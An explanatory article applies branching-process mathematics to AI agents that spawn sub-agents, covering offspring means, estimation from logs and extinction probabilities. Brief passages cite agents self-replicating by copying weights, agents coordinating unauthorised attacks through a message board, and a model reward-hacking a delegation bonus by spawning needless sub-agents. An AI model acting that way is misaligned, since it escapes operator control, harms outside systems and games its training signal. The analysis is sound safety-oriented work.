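# Branching-process models of AI agents that spawn sub-agents

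## Sub-agents and the branching process that describes them

A branching process is a mathematical model of a population in which each member leaves a random number of offspring. Biologists use it to study genes and family lines, and physicists use it to study chain reactions. It can also describe AI agents that start other AI agents. An agent here is one running instance of a language model that works towards a task using tools such as a file editor, a web search or a command line. If one of those tools starts another agent, and the new agent has the same tool, the number of agents the task will use isn't fixed in advance. The theory of branching processes gives the probability that such a population dies out, and its growth rate if it doesn't.

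### How one agent starts another

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a well-documented case. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the agent delegates by calling a tool named Agent with a message describing the task. The software then starts a new instance, the child (or sub-agent), which works with its own tools and its own context window, the text a model can take into account at once. When the child finishes, it sends its final report to the parent, the agent that started it. The child's searches, file contents and intermediate steps stay in its own transcript.

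A child normally starts fresh, without the parent's conversation or the contents of files the parent has already read. It has the task message, its own system prompt and, in most cases, the project's standing instructions and a snapshot of the code repository. The alternative is a fork, a child that starts with a copy of the parent's whole conversation and the same tools. A fresh child may need time to gather background that a fork already has. A fork can also be cheaper when the task needs that background, because its first request reuses text the system has already processed for the parent.

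A child agent can spawn children of its own only if it has the Agent tool. Claude Code lets children spawn by default, down to a fixed limit of three layers below the main conversation, and a user can remove the tool from any child's list. An agent without a spawning tool does the work itself and has no offspring, whatever its task.

Research systems work similarly. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty et al., 2026) gave a model a Python function that launches a new instance of the same model on a sub-task and returns the result to the parent. The parent can launch children all at once, or one after another when a later sub-task needs an earlier answer. The model determines the number and content of the sub-tasks. A branching model treats the number of children as random because two agents with similar tasks can start different numbers of them, and an observer can at best give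 the probabilities.

Training can change those probabilities. Gandhi and colleagues trained their models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for solving the assigned task and, in some experiments, a bonus for delegating well. The bonus depended on the share of children that succeeded. If it had depended on the number of successful children, the model could have increased its bonus simply by starting more of them.

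Spawning tools are not unique to one company. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and identified five themes across their designs, one of which was the emergence of delegation to sub-agents as a separate tool.

### A small spawning tree

Suppose a person asks an agent to look for security bugs in an online shop. This agent, the root agent, starts three children, one each for the login code, the database code and the payment code. The login agent finds two suspicious passages and starts a child to check each of them. The payment agent finds one and starts one checker. The database agent finds nothing and starts no children. One of the checkers can't settle its case by reading the code, so it starts a child to write a test. The test runs, each child returns its answer to the agent that started it, and no agent starts another.

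The root agent and all its descendants make up a spawning tree. A generation is the set of agents at the same number of spawning steps from the root, so the root alone is generation 0. For example, a tree whose generations have sizes 1, 3, 3 and 1 contains eight agents, and its generation 4 is empty. Once a generation is empty, every later one is empty too, and the tree has died out. This is called extinction, and it is the normal end of a work task, when the job is done and no agent needs further help.

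### The Galton–Watson process

The simplest model of such a tree comes from the Victorian statistician Francis Galton, who asked how likely a family name is to disappear. He counted only male offspring because names passed from father to son. Henry William Watson supplied a method for solving the problem using generating functions, which combine a list of probabilities into one formula. *Branching Processes* (2007), a set of online notes, gives the argument in modern form.

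The process runs in generations. Every member of a generation draws its number of children from the same offspring distribution, the list of probabilities p(0), p(1), p(2) and so on of having no child, one child, two children. Each draw is independent of every other draw, within a generation and across generations. If Xₙ is the size of generation n, then

Xₙ₊₁ = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_Xₙ,

where each Y is one member's number of children. The process starts from a single root, so X₀ = 1, and an empty generation has an empty successor.

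The definition has two consequences that make the model easy to analyze. First, any agent and its descendants form a tree with the same probability distribution as the whole tree. Second, the distribution of future generation sizes depends only on the number of agents in the current generation.

The most important single number is the offspring mean, m, the average number of children an agent starts over its whole life:

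m = 0·p(0) + 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + …

Each of the Xₙ agents in generation n starts m children on average, so the expected size of the next generation, given Xₙ, is mXₙ. With one root agent in generation 0, the expected size of generation n is therefore mⁿ.

If m is below one, the process is subcritical. The expected size shrinks with each generation, and the tree is certain to die out. If m is above one, the process is supercritical. The expected size grows without limit, and the tree has some chance of never dying out, though it may also end early. If m equals one, the process is critical. The expected size of every generation is exactly one agent, yet the tree is still certain to die out unless every agent always starts exactly one child. The expected size is an average over all possible trees. Most of them have died out by generation 50, but a few are large enough to keep the average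 at one.

When m is greater than one, mⁿ is also an average over all trees, including those that have already ended and count as zero, so the trees still alive at generation n are larger than mⁿ on average.

### A running example

One invented example will serve throughout. Its numbers are an illustration and describe no real system. Each agent lasts 10 minutes and starts a Poisson number of children with mean 1.5. The Poisson distribution is the standard one for counts of events that occur independently at a steady average rate; here it gives an agent a 22% chance of no children, 33% of one, 25% of two, 13% of three and 7% of four or more. The process is supercritical, and the expected sizes of the generations follow from mⁿ:

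| Generation | Expected number of agents | Expected total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (root) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.5² = 2.25 | 4.75 |
| 3 | 1.5³ ≈ 3.38 | 8.13 |
| 4 | 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06 | 13.19 |

One request leads to an average of about 13 agents by the fourth generation, but 22% of requests lead to only one agent because the root agent starts no sub-agents.

The mean alone is not enough to answer such questions. An agent that starts ten children with probability 0.15 and otherwise none also has an offspring mean of 1.5, and the table above holds for it unchanged. Yet 85% of its trees end at the root, and the others begin with ten children. *Branching Processes* suggests a comparison of this sort as an exercise.

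The 10-minute lifetime has not mattered so far, because the Galton–Watson process counts generations and does not track time. But it does imply that the agents in the example hand work over without waiting for the results, since a parent that waited for a 10-minute child to report would itself have to last longer than 10 minutes. Real software can work either way. In an interactive Claude Code session, a child that has started children of its own waits for their results before it finishes. In some other set-ups it does not wait, and a grandchild that outlives its parent reports to the main conversation. Waiting does not change the size of a generation, but it increases the number of agents alive at the same time.

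### How many agents run at once in 2026

Populations of agents are already large. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the open question of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the group that found the proof as "on the order of 10,000 concurrent agents". The group found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Earlier, nearly 100 agents had worked for about 50 hours on a related question about the Euler equations.

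Anthropic gave a larger figure nine days later. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August.

Neither number is evidence of agents multiplying on their own. According to OpenAI, its staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, moved agents over from other problems when Navier–Stokes looked promising, and used another AI tool to pass useful insights between groups. OpenAI's account does not mention agents starting other agents. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* likewise reported that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the 10,000 agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reported Anthropic's statement that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area of research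 and development that the company had measured.

A count of the agents running at one moment does not show how many were started by other agents. Thirty thousand agents could all be roots, each started by a person or a scheduling program, with an offspring mean of zero. They could also be a few hundred roots with deep trees of sub-agents beneath them. Only a record of which agent started which can distinguish the two cases.

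### Spawning, copying and recruiting

Talk of AI systems that "replicate" runs together three processes that need separate treatment.

Agents spawn sub-agents inside software that permits it. A sub-agent runs through the same service as its parent, on computing power that the operator already pays for or controls. The operator can withdraw the tool used for spawning or end the session.

Copying a model means moving its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, to another machine and running it there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed that models can do this in deliberately vulnerable test set-ups. Such a copy can keep running after the original operator has shut everything down, which a child in Claude Code cannot.

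Recruiting adds existing agents to a joint activity, so the number engaged in the activity grows while the total number running stays the same. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) classifies the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident as recruiting because agents inside OpenAI's infrastructure used a message board to share discoveries about vulnerabilities and coordinate unauthorised attacks on outside systems.

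The same mathematics can serve all three, provided the modeller defines what counts as a member of the population. Crawley and Tanaka study misaligned agents that acquire computing resources, and they count a controlling agent and its sub-agents as one unit when the agents act as one system. By that count, the eight agents in the online-shop example are a population of one. A growth rate for these units therefore doesn't estimate m for spawning, and m for spawning doesn't estimate that growth rate. For example, an agent can start 1.5 children on average inside its permitted software and be unable to copy itself elsewhere.

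A population of agents, like other populations, grows when additions outpace losses, so one successful addition is little evidence of growth. In a Galton–Watson process, every member drops out after one generation, so an average of one child per agent only replaces the parent. The expected population size grows when the average number of children per agent, m, is greater than 1.

### Useful work and its risks

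Most spawning is ordinary division of labour, and an agent barred from spawning would lose the benefits. A child can read ten thousand lines of test output and return only the three failures, which keeps the other lines out of its parent's context. Several children can each read part of a document that is too long for one context window. Gandhi and colleagues found that their trained agents could solve tasks beyond the base model's context window, handle problems much harder than those in training, and finish up to 2.5 times faster than a single agent when the work split into parallel parts. In their tests, agents delegated up to ten levels deep.

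The most obvious risk is cost. Each child sends its own requests to the model and uses its own tokens, the units of text that providers use to measure usage. If every agent in the running example costs the same, a task that the user thinks of as one agent's work is expected to cost about 13 times as much as a single agent by generation 4, and each further generation is expected to cost 50% more than the one before.

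Oversight also weakens with depth. A parent receives a child's report but not the steps behind it, and in an interactive Claude Code session only the top-level child's summary returns to the person. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stores each child's transcript in a file and deletes it after 30 days by default, so someone can still check the steps by reading the file before then. A report may also pass on instructions planted in web pages or files the child read. Claude Code scans each report for text that imitates system messages before the parent reads it, but the scan does not determine whether the text is malicious.

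Claude Code's built-in child agents inherit the parent conversation's permission rules. If the main conversation runs in a mode that skips permission prompts, its children do too, even when their own definitions specify a stricter mode. If a user approves one background child's request for the rest of the session, the approval covers the whole session, not just that child. These arrangements are convenient with two or three children. In a tree with hundreds of agents, one such decision can let all of them delete files or send messages, and a mistake by any one of them can do harm.

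An offspring mean above one is a danger only when it persists generation after generation because the tasks don't get smaller. It was reasonable, for example, for the root of the online-shop tree to start three children.

### What the simple model leaves out

The Galton–Watson process is a starting point, and the running example rests on four assumptions that real agents break:

- Independence. Each agent draws its number of children without regard to the others. In practice, siblings that run into the same broken server may all start helpers at once.
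- One type. All agents share one offspring distribution. Claude Code alone ships with several kinds of child, among them a read-only searcher and a general-purpose worker, and there is no reason to expect the same number of children from both.
- A constant mean. The value of m is the same in generation 10 as in generation 1. Gandhi and colleagues observed that delegated sub-tasks are often simpler than the task they come from, which should pull the mean down with depth. An agent that hands on its whole task unsolved would feel no such pull.
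- Unlimited compute. Every child starts at once, however many agents are already running. In Claude Code the children's requests count towards the same usage limits as the main conversation's, so a large enough tree must slow down or stop.

Of the four, the constant mean matters most for whether a tree ends. In the running example, if m fell from 1.5 to 0.9 after the second generation, the expected sizes of the first two generations would stay the same, but extinction would become certain.

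## Measuring how many children an agent has

The offspring mean, m, depends on an agent's model, instructions and tasks together, so nobody can read it off the agent's source code. *THREAD* (Schroeder, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system in which a language model hands sub-problems to new instances of itself. A few worked examples in the prompt set its spawning behaviour, so changing the examples can change m. Anyone measuring m therefore has to use records of what agents did, and must first decide which agents to count.

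### Which agents to count

In a small invented example, a root agent with a research question starts two planners and one reader. Planners can start agents, while readers can only read a source and report. One planner starts three readers and the other starts two. The finished tree has nine agents, and all but the root are children, which makes eight.

Counting every agent gives m = 8/9, about 0.89. Counting only the agents that can spawn, the root and the two planners, gives two children among three agents, so m = 2/3, about 0.67. Either count works if the modeller uses it for both children and parents. Dividing all eight children by only the three agents that can spawn gives 2.67, which would mean explosive growth in a tree that has already stopped. Every agent counted as a child has to be counted as a possible parent too, with a zero if it spawns none.

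A cost estimate should count every agent, because agents that can't spawn also use tokens. To tell whether a tree can keep growing, it is simpler to count only agents that can spawn. Both averages fall on the same side of one. Suppose an agent that can spawn starts on average u children that can also spawn and v that can't. If u is below one, the average number of children per agent, counting every agent over many finished trees, is (u + v)/(1 + v), which is also below one.

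The choice can be less obvious in real systems. *WebSwarm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a web-search system with four kinds of agent. An "atom" agent looks up one narrow fact and can't delegate. Two other kinds, one for tracking down an unknown target and one for listing all the members of a set, can start only atoms, so their lines end with their children. The "wide" kind, which collects similar information about many things, can start any of the four, including more wide agents. A WebSwarm tree can therefore keep growing only through wide agents that start other wide agents, so the number to count when studying extinction is how many wide agents each wide agent starts.

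An agent that is able to spawn may still have no children. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a leaf as an agent with no children, which suits its purpose of rewarding a model for splitting tasks well. A measurement of m, the mean number of children per agent, has to include the leaves. Without them, every remaining agent would have at least one child, so the average couldn't fall below one. In the online-shop tree, four of the eight agents started a total of seven children, so the average is 1.75 over those four and 0.88 over all eight.

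### Splitting the mean into factors

Between an agent's decision to delegate and a child at work, there are two places where the child can be lost. The surrounding software or a person may refuse the request, and an approved child may crash before it does anything. So

m = attempts per agent × approval rate (p) × share of approved children that start and work.

In the running example, 100 agents might make 250 attempts, of which 200 are approved and 150 produce a working child (these counts are invented, like the example). That gives 2.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 1.5 children per agent. The product is exact because each factor is a ratio of totals and the totals cancel: 250/100 × 200/250 × 150/200 = 150/100. It need not be exact if the approval rate is calculated for each agent and then averaged, because an agent with one attempt would count as much as an agent with fifty.

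The factors are worth recording separately because they can change for unrelated reasons. If an engineer fixes the fault that crashes a quarter of the approved children, and nothing else changes, m rises from 1.5 to 2.0 even though agents try to delegate no more often than before.

Fixing a fault usually also changes how many children agents try to start. In THREAD, a parent whose child returns no result can start another child on the same sub-problem, so some attempts replace failed ones and wouldn't happen if the fault were fixed. Refusals can also lead to repeat attempts, so a lower approval rate reduces m in proportion only if agents don't ask again. A log that marks retries lets the modeller check for both.

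### Dividing children by finished parents

The estimate itself is a single division:

estimated m = children started by finished agents ÷ number of finished agents.

Harris's estimator of m, the mean number of children per agent, divides the total number of children by the total number of agents that could have had them, including childless ones. Statisticians usually write it in terms of generation sizes, as (X₁ + … + Xₙ)/(X₀ + … + Xₙ₋₁). It is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of m that makes the observed data most probable, and it needs no assumption about the shape of the offspring distribution. *On qualitative robustness of the Lotka–Nagaev estimator for the offspring mean* (Schuhmacher, Sturm and Zähle, 2014) points out that this holds even for an observer who has the entire family tree, so knowing which agent started which doesn't improve the estimate.

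The estimated mean number of children per agent has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of √(σ²/N), where σ² is the variance of the number of children per agent and N is the number of finished agents.

In an invented log of 200 finished agents, 110 started no children, 20 started one, 20 started two, 20 started three, 20 started four, and 10 started six. That makes 260 children, with a variance of 3.1 in the number per agent. The estimated mean is 260/200 = 1.3 children per agent, with a standard error of √(3.1/200) ≈ 0.124. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 1.06 to 1.54, so its lower end is only slightly above one. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on each side would take about 1,200 finished agents.

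The variance in the number of children per agent is more than twice the mean, because over half the agents have no children and a few have six. A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, so assuming one would have given an interval of 1.14 to 1.46, which is too narrow.

Some logs record only the size of each generation. If m is above one, the variance σ² can still be estimated from these sizes, and *Statistical inference for epidemic processes in a homogeneous community* (2020) gives conditions for estimating both m and σ² this way. A generation of X agents has mX children on average, with variance σ²X, so the scatter in the ratios of successive generation sizes depends on σ². *Self-normalized Cramer moderate deviations for a supercritical Galton-Watson process* (2021) uses the same scatter to test a proposed value of m. Both methods suit trees that have run for many generations.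 Agent trees are often shallow, and for those a record of each agent's children is much more useful.

One tree rarely provides enough data for a reliable estimate. Schuhmacher and colleagues note that when m is one or less, the estimate from a single process doesn't converge on the true value, however long one waits, because the process dies out and produces no more data. An operator with thousands of root agents can avoid this problem by totalling the children and the parents across all the trees.

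But agents in the same tree work on the same task, and often depend on the same broken server, so their numbers of children aren't independent. Suppose the 200 agents came from 10 trees of 20 agents each, and the correlation between the numbers of children of two agents in the same tree is 0.1. The usual correction for grouped data multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The interval becomes 0.88 to 1.72, so we can no longer conclude that m is above one. It is safer to compute the interval by resampling whole trees from the log many times and measuring how much the estimate varies.

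### Errors and how they show

Agents that are still running haven't finished having children. In the invented log, 200 finished agents have 260 children, so more than 60 of those children must still be at work. Suppose that by now the 10 trees contain 300 agents in all. Then 290 of them are children, because only the roots are not, and dividing all children by all agents gives 0.97. This ratio is below one whatever the true mean, simply because every tree has one more agent than it has children. (A log of finished trees has the same flaw for the same reason.)

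Counting only finished agents removes most of the error. If parents wait for their children's reports, childless agents finish first, so a log read too early has too many of them among its finished agents. An analyst can correct this by selecting agents by when they started instead of when they finished. In the running example, where every agent lasts 10 minutes, the analyst would leave out agents that started in the last 10 minutes. Where lifetimes vary, the cut-off has to be early enough for every selected agent to have finished. Computing m separately for each hour of starting times can reveal the error. If m is low for the latest hours but rises to normal when recomputed the next day, some agents from those hours were still running at the first reading.

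A depth limit causes a different kind of undercount. With a limit of three generations below the root, the running example has an expected 8.13 agents per tree, of which 7.13 are children. The ratio is 0.88, although the agents that were allowed to spawn had a mean of 1.5 children. A sign of such a limit is that no agent at a particular depth ever has children. Leaving that last generation out of the denominator, while still counting its members as children, gives 7.13/4.75 = 1.5 again. The corrected figure may still differ from the mean without a limit, because an agent that knows its children can't delegate may divide the work differently.

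A few agents with very many children can strongly affect the estimate of m. In the invented log, the ten agents with six children each are 5% of the agents but account for 23% of the children. Adding one agent with 100 children raises the estimate from 1.3 to 1.79 and widens the interval to between 0.80 and 2.78. An analyst can check for this sensitivity by removing the largest few families and computing m again.

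The problem is worse if the log contains no agent with a very large number of children. If one agent in a thousand starts 1,000 children, that adds about one to the mean, m, which can turn a safely subcritical system into a supercritical one. A log of 200 agents has an 82% chance of missing every such agent. Schuhmacher and colleagues proved a related result for a simpler estimator, the size of the latest generation divided by the size of the one before. For supercritical processes, a small change in the offspring distribution is guaranteed to have only a small effect on the estimates if very large families contribute little to the mean across all the distributions under consideration. A fixed maximum number of children per agent is enough to meet this condition, so a cap makes m easier to measure as well as lowering it.

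*Inference for conditioned Galton-Watson trees from their Harris path* (2016) shows that an analyst who sees only trees selected for their total size can't determine m without further assumptions. A team that studies only trees large enough to trigger a billing alert has nearly the same problem.

### When subtasks shrink with depth

All of this assumes that m, the mean number of children per agent, is the same at every depth. If subtasks get simpler with depth, as THREAD (Schroeder et al.) describes, agents should spawn fewer children at deeper levels, and a mean of 1.5 measured near the root has little bearing on whether the tree ends.

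Some software could make spawning fade by design. The system in *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) scores each request from 0 to 10 on features such as its length and the number of separate things it asks for, and splits only requests that reach a threshold. If a system also scored each subtask this way, short and simple subtasks would fall below the threshold and their agents would have no children.

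The objection is right about many tasks, and the way to handle it is to measure the mean generation by generation. Write m₀ for the average number of children of root agents, m₁ for that of their children, and so on. Each estimate is the number of children started by one generation divided by the number of agents in that generation, added up over all trees. The reasoning that gave mⁿ for a constant mean now gives the product of the means before generation n:

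expected size of generation n = m₀ × m₁ × … × mₙ₋₁.

The next table gives an invented log of 100 finished trees. Its intervals use the Poisson variance for simplicity.

| Generation | Agents | Their children | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (root) | 100 | 240 | 2.40 | 2.10–2.70 |
| 1 | 240 | 288 | 1.20 | 1.06–1.34 |
| 2 | 288 | 173 | 0.60 | 0.51–0.69 |
| 3 | 173 | 52 | 0.30 | 0.22–0.38 |
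| 4 | 52 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.01–0.18 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | too few agents |

The expected size of generation 3 is 2.4 × 1.2 × 0.6 ≈ 1.73 agents per root, which matches the 173 agents in the log. Pooling all generations gives a mean of 758/858 ≈ 0.88 children per agent. If that mean were constant, the expected size of generation 2 would be 0.88² ≈ 0.78 agents per root, but the log has 2.88. These trees grow quickly, reach their largest generation early and then stop.

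Pooling can also hide growth. Suppose 100 roots start only 30 children in total, because most tasks are easy, but every later agent has 1.2 children on average. The next three generations have about 36, 43 and 52 agents. Over the first four generations of parents, the pooled estimate is 161/209, or 0.77, which looks safe even though any tree that gets past its root grows by an average of 20% per generation.

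The generation means can also be misleading, because deep generations come mostly from trees with hard tasks. Suppose half the roots have easy tasks and half have hard ones, with means of 0.5 and 1.5 children per agent respectively at every depth. The combined means for generations 0, 1 and 2 are then 1.0, 1.25 and 1.4. They rise even though no agent's behaviour depends on its depth. This effect could hide a real decline in children per agent with depth, so it is better to compare generations among trees with similar root tasks.

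How reliable the fading is depends on the work. In an open-ended search, what one agent finds can create tasks that nobody foresaw. Song and colleagues designed WebSwarm to allow for this, so a parent can read its children's results and start more. When they removed a preliminary step in which an agent checks how the relevant information is laid out on the web, the average number of web-tool calls rose from 137 to 240 on one benchmark and from 204 to 331 on another, with answers of about the same quality. They attribute the increase to redundant or badly aimed expansion of the tree. Tool calls are only a rough stand-in for agents, but the tasks were the same size in both conditions, so task size can't explain the extra calls.

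Training can also counteract the fading. When Gandhi and colleagues tried a bonus for the number of successful children, the model learned to launch many sub-agents on easy, unnecessary subtasks. The number of sub-agents grew uncontrollably within 50 training steps, even though the subtasks had become easier, and the success rate collapsed after step 40. The reward that Lyu and colleagues use for splitting tasks has a subtler gap. When a tree solves its task, one part of the reward credits each delegation with the share of the tree's leaves that descend from it. That part does not require the task to shrink. An agent that passes its whole task to a single child gets full credit, because every leaf descends from that child.

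These cases are a reason to check for fading in each system, and again after each new version of the model. They don't show that subtasks usually fail to shrink.

### What recursive-agent systems have published

Developers of recursive agents publish success rates, costs and depths much more often than numbers of children. Gandhi and colleagues report the most informative depth figures, which vary widely between tasks.

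On Oolong-Real, a set of questions about very long game transcripts, nearly all successful trees stopped at depth 1, with the root splitting the text among one layer of children. On TextCraft-Synth, a game in which players make items out of other items, the depth of delegation increased with the depth of the recipes. On hard tasks, it exceeded the training limit of 6 when the test limit was 12. On DeepDive, a set of research questions that need a chain of web searches, the average maximum depth was 2.9 on tasks that a single agent could also solve and 4 on tasks that only the recursive agent solved.

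The limit on DeepDive was also 4. Essentially every tree in that last group must have reached it, so we can't tell from these data whether spawning was about to taper off or the limit cut it off. Limits this tight are common. Lyu and colleagues allow a depth of 3. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a design in which every child has the same ability to spawn as its parent, and its default limit is also 3.

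Depth alone doesn't determine m, because a tree of depth 4 may be a chain of five agents or contain hundreds. If each agent's steps, meaning its rounds of action, are capped, the total number of steps gives a lower bound on the number of agents. On Oolong-Real, the recursive system took an average of 61.5 steps per task, and Gandhi and colleagues allowed each agent 15. If that limit held in testing, the average tree had at least 61.5/15 = 4.1 agents. Nearly all the children were at depth 1, so m₀ would be at least about 3 and m₁ close to zero, a pattern that no constant mean can describe. The same calculation for DeepDive, with 121.2 steps and a limit of 25 per agent, gives at least 4.8 agents per tree, but how they were spread over the generations is unknown.

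Song and colleagues have an agent that lists the members of a set run three search paths in parallel. Because they fixed this number in advance, it isn't evidence of how many children a model would start if left to decide.

All these figures come from benchmarks. A search of research papers found no measured offspring mean for agents in everyday use, though companies may well have one in their own records. Weak evidence suggests that it would be low for many users. Rombaut cites an analysis by Galster and colleagues of 2,926 code repositories, which found that developers rarely write configurations for sub-agents. But tools such as Claude Code have built-in sub-agents that need no configuration, so agents working in a repository without one may still spawn many children. To establish the mean, a company would have to publish, for each generation, how many agents finished and how many children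 they had started.

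## Calculating the chance that a spawning tree dies out

A log of how many children each finished agent had gives the whole offspring distribution as well as its mean. An operator can use that distribution to calculate the extinction probability, q, which is the chance that a spawning tree ends on its own. A budget or time limit will eventually stop any tree that doesn't, so in practice 1 − q is roughly the chance that a tree is still growing when it hits a limit.

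### The generating function and its equation

A tree dies out only if the tree of every child of the root dies out. If the root has no children, that has already happened. If it has one child, the chance is q, because the child's tree follows the same probabilities as the whole tree. Two children have independent trees, so both die out with probability q², and k children's trees all die out with probability qᵏ. Weighting each case by how likely it is gives

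q = p(0) + p(1)q + p(2)q² + p(3)q³ + …

The right-hand side is the generating function of the offspring distribution,

f(s) = p(0) + p(1)s + p(2)s² + p(3)s³ + …,

with q in place of s. So q solves the equation q = f(q).

The equation f(s) = s always has the solution s = 1, because the probabilities add up to one. When there are two solutions between 0 and 1, the extinction probability, q, is the smaller. A graph of f shows when a smaller one exists. The curve starts at height p(0) when s = 0, bends upwards, and reaches height 1 at s = 1, where its slope is the offspring mean, m. If m is above one, the curve is steeper than the diagonal line f(s) = s at that point, so it lies below the diagonal just before it. If some agents have no children, the curve starts above the diagonal, so it must cross in between, at s = q. If m is one or less, the curve stays above the diagonal until s = 1 and q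 = 1, unless every agent always has exactly one child.

Take an agent that makes two attempts to start a child, where the surrounding software approves each attempt independently with probability 0.75. It has no children with probability 0.25² = 0.0625, one with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375, and two with probability 0.75² = 0.5625. The mean is 1.5, and the equation is

q = 0.0625 + 0.375q + 0.5625q².

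Multiplying by 16 and collecting terms gives 9q² − 10q + 1 = 0, or (9q − 1)(q − 1) = 0. The solutions are 1/9 and 1, and q is the smaller, about 0.11. Sébastien Roch's textbook chapter *Branching Processes* solves the same problem for any approval rate p. With two attempts per agent, q = ((1 − p)/p)² when p is above one half, and extinction is certain otherwise. Lowering the approval rate from 0.75 to 0.6 raises q from 0.11 to 0.44.

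### Solving the equation by iteration

Most offspring distributions don't give a quadratic equation, but a spreadsheet can solve the equation by iteration. Let qₙ be the probability that generation n is empty. Generation 0 contains the root, so q₀ = 0. Generation n + 1 is empty exactly when each child of the root has no descendants n steps below it, so qₙ₊₁ = f(qₙ). Applying f repeatedly, starting from 0, gives the chance of extinction by each generation.

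The Poisson distribution with mean 1.5, from the running example, has f(s) = e^(1.5(s − 1)). These figures illustrate that invented example:

| Generation | Probability that it is empty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 0.312 |
| 3 | 0.356 |
| 4 | 0.381 |
| 5 | 0.395 |
| 10 | 0.415 |
| Limit (q) | 0.417 |

The iteration also shows why the smaller solution is the probability that the tree dies out. The values start at 0 and can only rise. Because f is increasing, a value below a solution stays at or below it after the next step, so the sequence can't exceed the smaller solution.

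Most trees that die out do so early. In the running example, 39.5% of trees have ended by generation 5, which is 95% of all those that ever will. *The Branching Process* (Xia, 2025), a review for ecologists and evolutionary biologists, averages the extinction time over only the trees that end. That average is 2.1 in the example, so the first empty generation is typically about the second.

When the mean is below one, the same steps give an extinction probability of 1. In Xia's invented example, a hornet queen leaves zero, one or two daughter queens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the mean is 0.7. The chance that her line has died out is 0.5 after one generation, 0.7 after two, 0.81 after three and 0.87 after four. The equation's other solution is 2.5, which can't be a probability.

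If subtasks shrink with depth, each generation has its own generating function, and the calculation runs from the deepest generation up to the root. We can check it against the invented log of 100 trees, where mean offspring per agent fell from 2.4 to 0.1. If each generation's offspring distribution is Poisson, the chance that generation 3 is empty is f₀(f₁(f₂(0))) = 0.37, where f₀ is the root's generating function. For generation 5 the chance is 0.95, so about five trees in 100 should reach it, and the log contained five agents in that generation.

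### Equal means with very different outcomes

The binomial example with two attempts and the Poisson example both have a mean of 1.5 children, yet one gives q = 0.11 and the other 0.42. Other distributions with the same mean go much higher:

| Offspring distribution (mean 1.5) | Agents with no children | Variance | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial: two attempts, 75% approved | 6% | 0.375 | 0.11 |
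| Poisson | 22% | 1.5 | 0.42 |
| Geometric | 40% | 3.75 | 0.67 |
| Ten children with probability 0.15, otherwise none | 85% | 12.75 | 0.91 |
| Negative binomial, dispersion 0.1 | 76% | 24 | 0.93 |

If an agent keeps deciding whether to start one more child, with the same 60% chance of going ahead each time, its number of children follows a geometric distribution. The probability that the tree dies out is then 1/m.

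If a few agents start most of the children, many others must start none. A young tree has so few agents that all of them can easily be childless, in which case the tree dies out. The chance of dying out, q, also depends on how many children the other agents start. The distribution with ten children or none has more childless agents than the negative binomial but a slightly lower q, because an agent that spawns always starts ten children, and the ten trees that grow from them rarely all die out.

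The negative binomial comes from epidemiology. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, argued that the average number of people each patient infects can hide large differences between patients. Their main example was SARS, which spread partly through events where one person infected unusually many others. In their model, each patient has their own average, drawn from a skewed distribution called the gamma, and the number of people they actually infect is drawn from a Poisson distribution with that average. The resulting counts follow a negative binomial distribution. A low value of its dispersion parameter means that patients differ greatly in how many people they infect. According to *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants*, a dispersion of 0.1 means that roughly 10% of infected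 people cause 80% of new infections, and the original strain of the COVID-19 virus had a dispersion close to 0.1.

For a mean m and dispersion 0.1, the generating function is f(s) = (1 + 10m(1 − s))^(−0.1). Iterating it with m = 1.5 gives an extinction probability of q ≈ 0.93, so only about 7% of trees keep growing. In the Poisson case 58% keep growing, but the expected size of each generation is the same, so the surviving trees must be far larger on average when the dispersion is 0.1.

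Agents could plausibly behave like this if most do their own work while a few coordinators start dozens of children. Nobody has published a dispersion value for agents. The model also draws each child's number of children independently, so the child of a heavy spawner is no more likely than any other agent to spawn heavily. A parent that passes its instructions to delegate on to its children could break that assumption.

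Estimates of dispersion depend heavily on which members of the tree an analyst counts. In *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology*, leaving out the cases at the ends of the trees raised the dispersion estimates about tenfold. Leaving childless agents out of a spawning log would likewise raise the dispersion estimate, and it would also inflate m. Both errors make the estimate of q too low.

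Data and forecasts also show that offspring distributions with the same mean can give different chances of dying out. Linda Allen's article *Branching Processes* describes how Alfred Lotka fitted a distribution in 1931 to the number of sons born to American men of the 1920s. The mean was 1.25 sons, and a man's male line had a 5/6 (about 0.83) chance of dying out. A Poisson distribution with that mean would give 0.63. *Scenario analysis for potential community spread of Andes virus (ANDV)* used generating functions to study outbreaks of a virus that can pass between people. With a mean of 2.12 new infections per case and no countermeasures, over 70% of simulated outbreaks that began with one case died out within 120 days. A Poisson distribution with the same mean gives a 17% chance of ever dying out.

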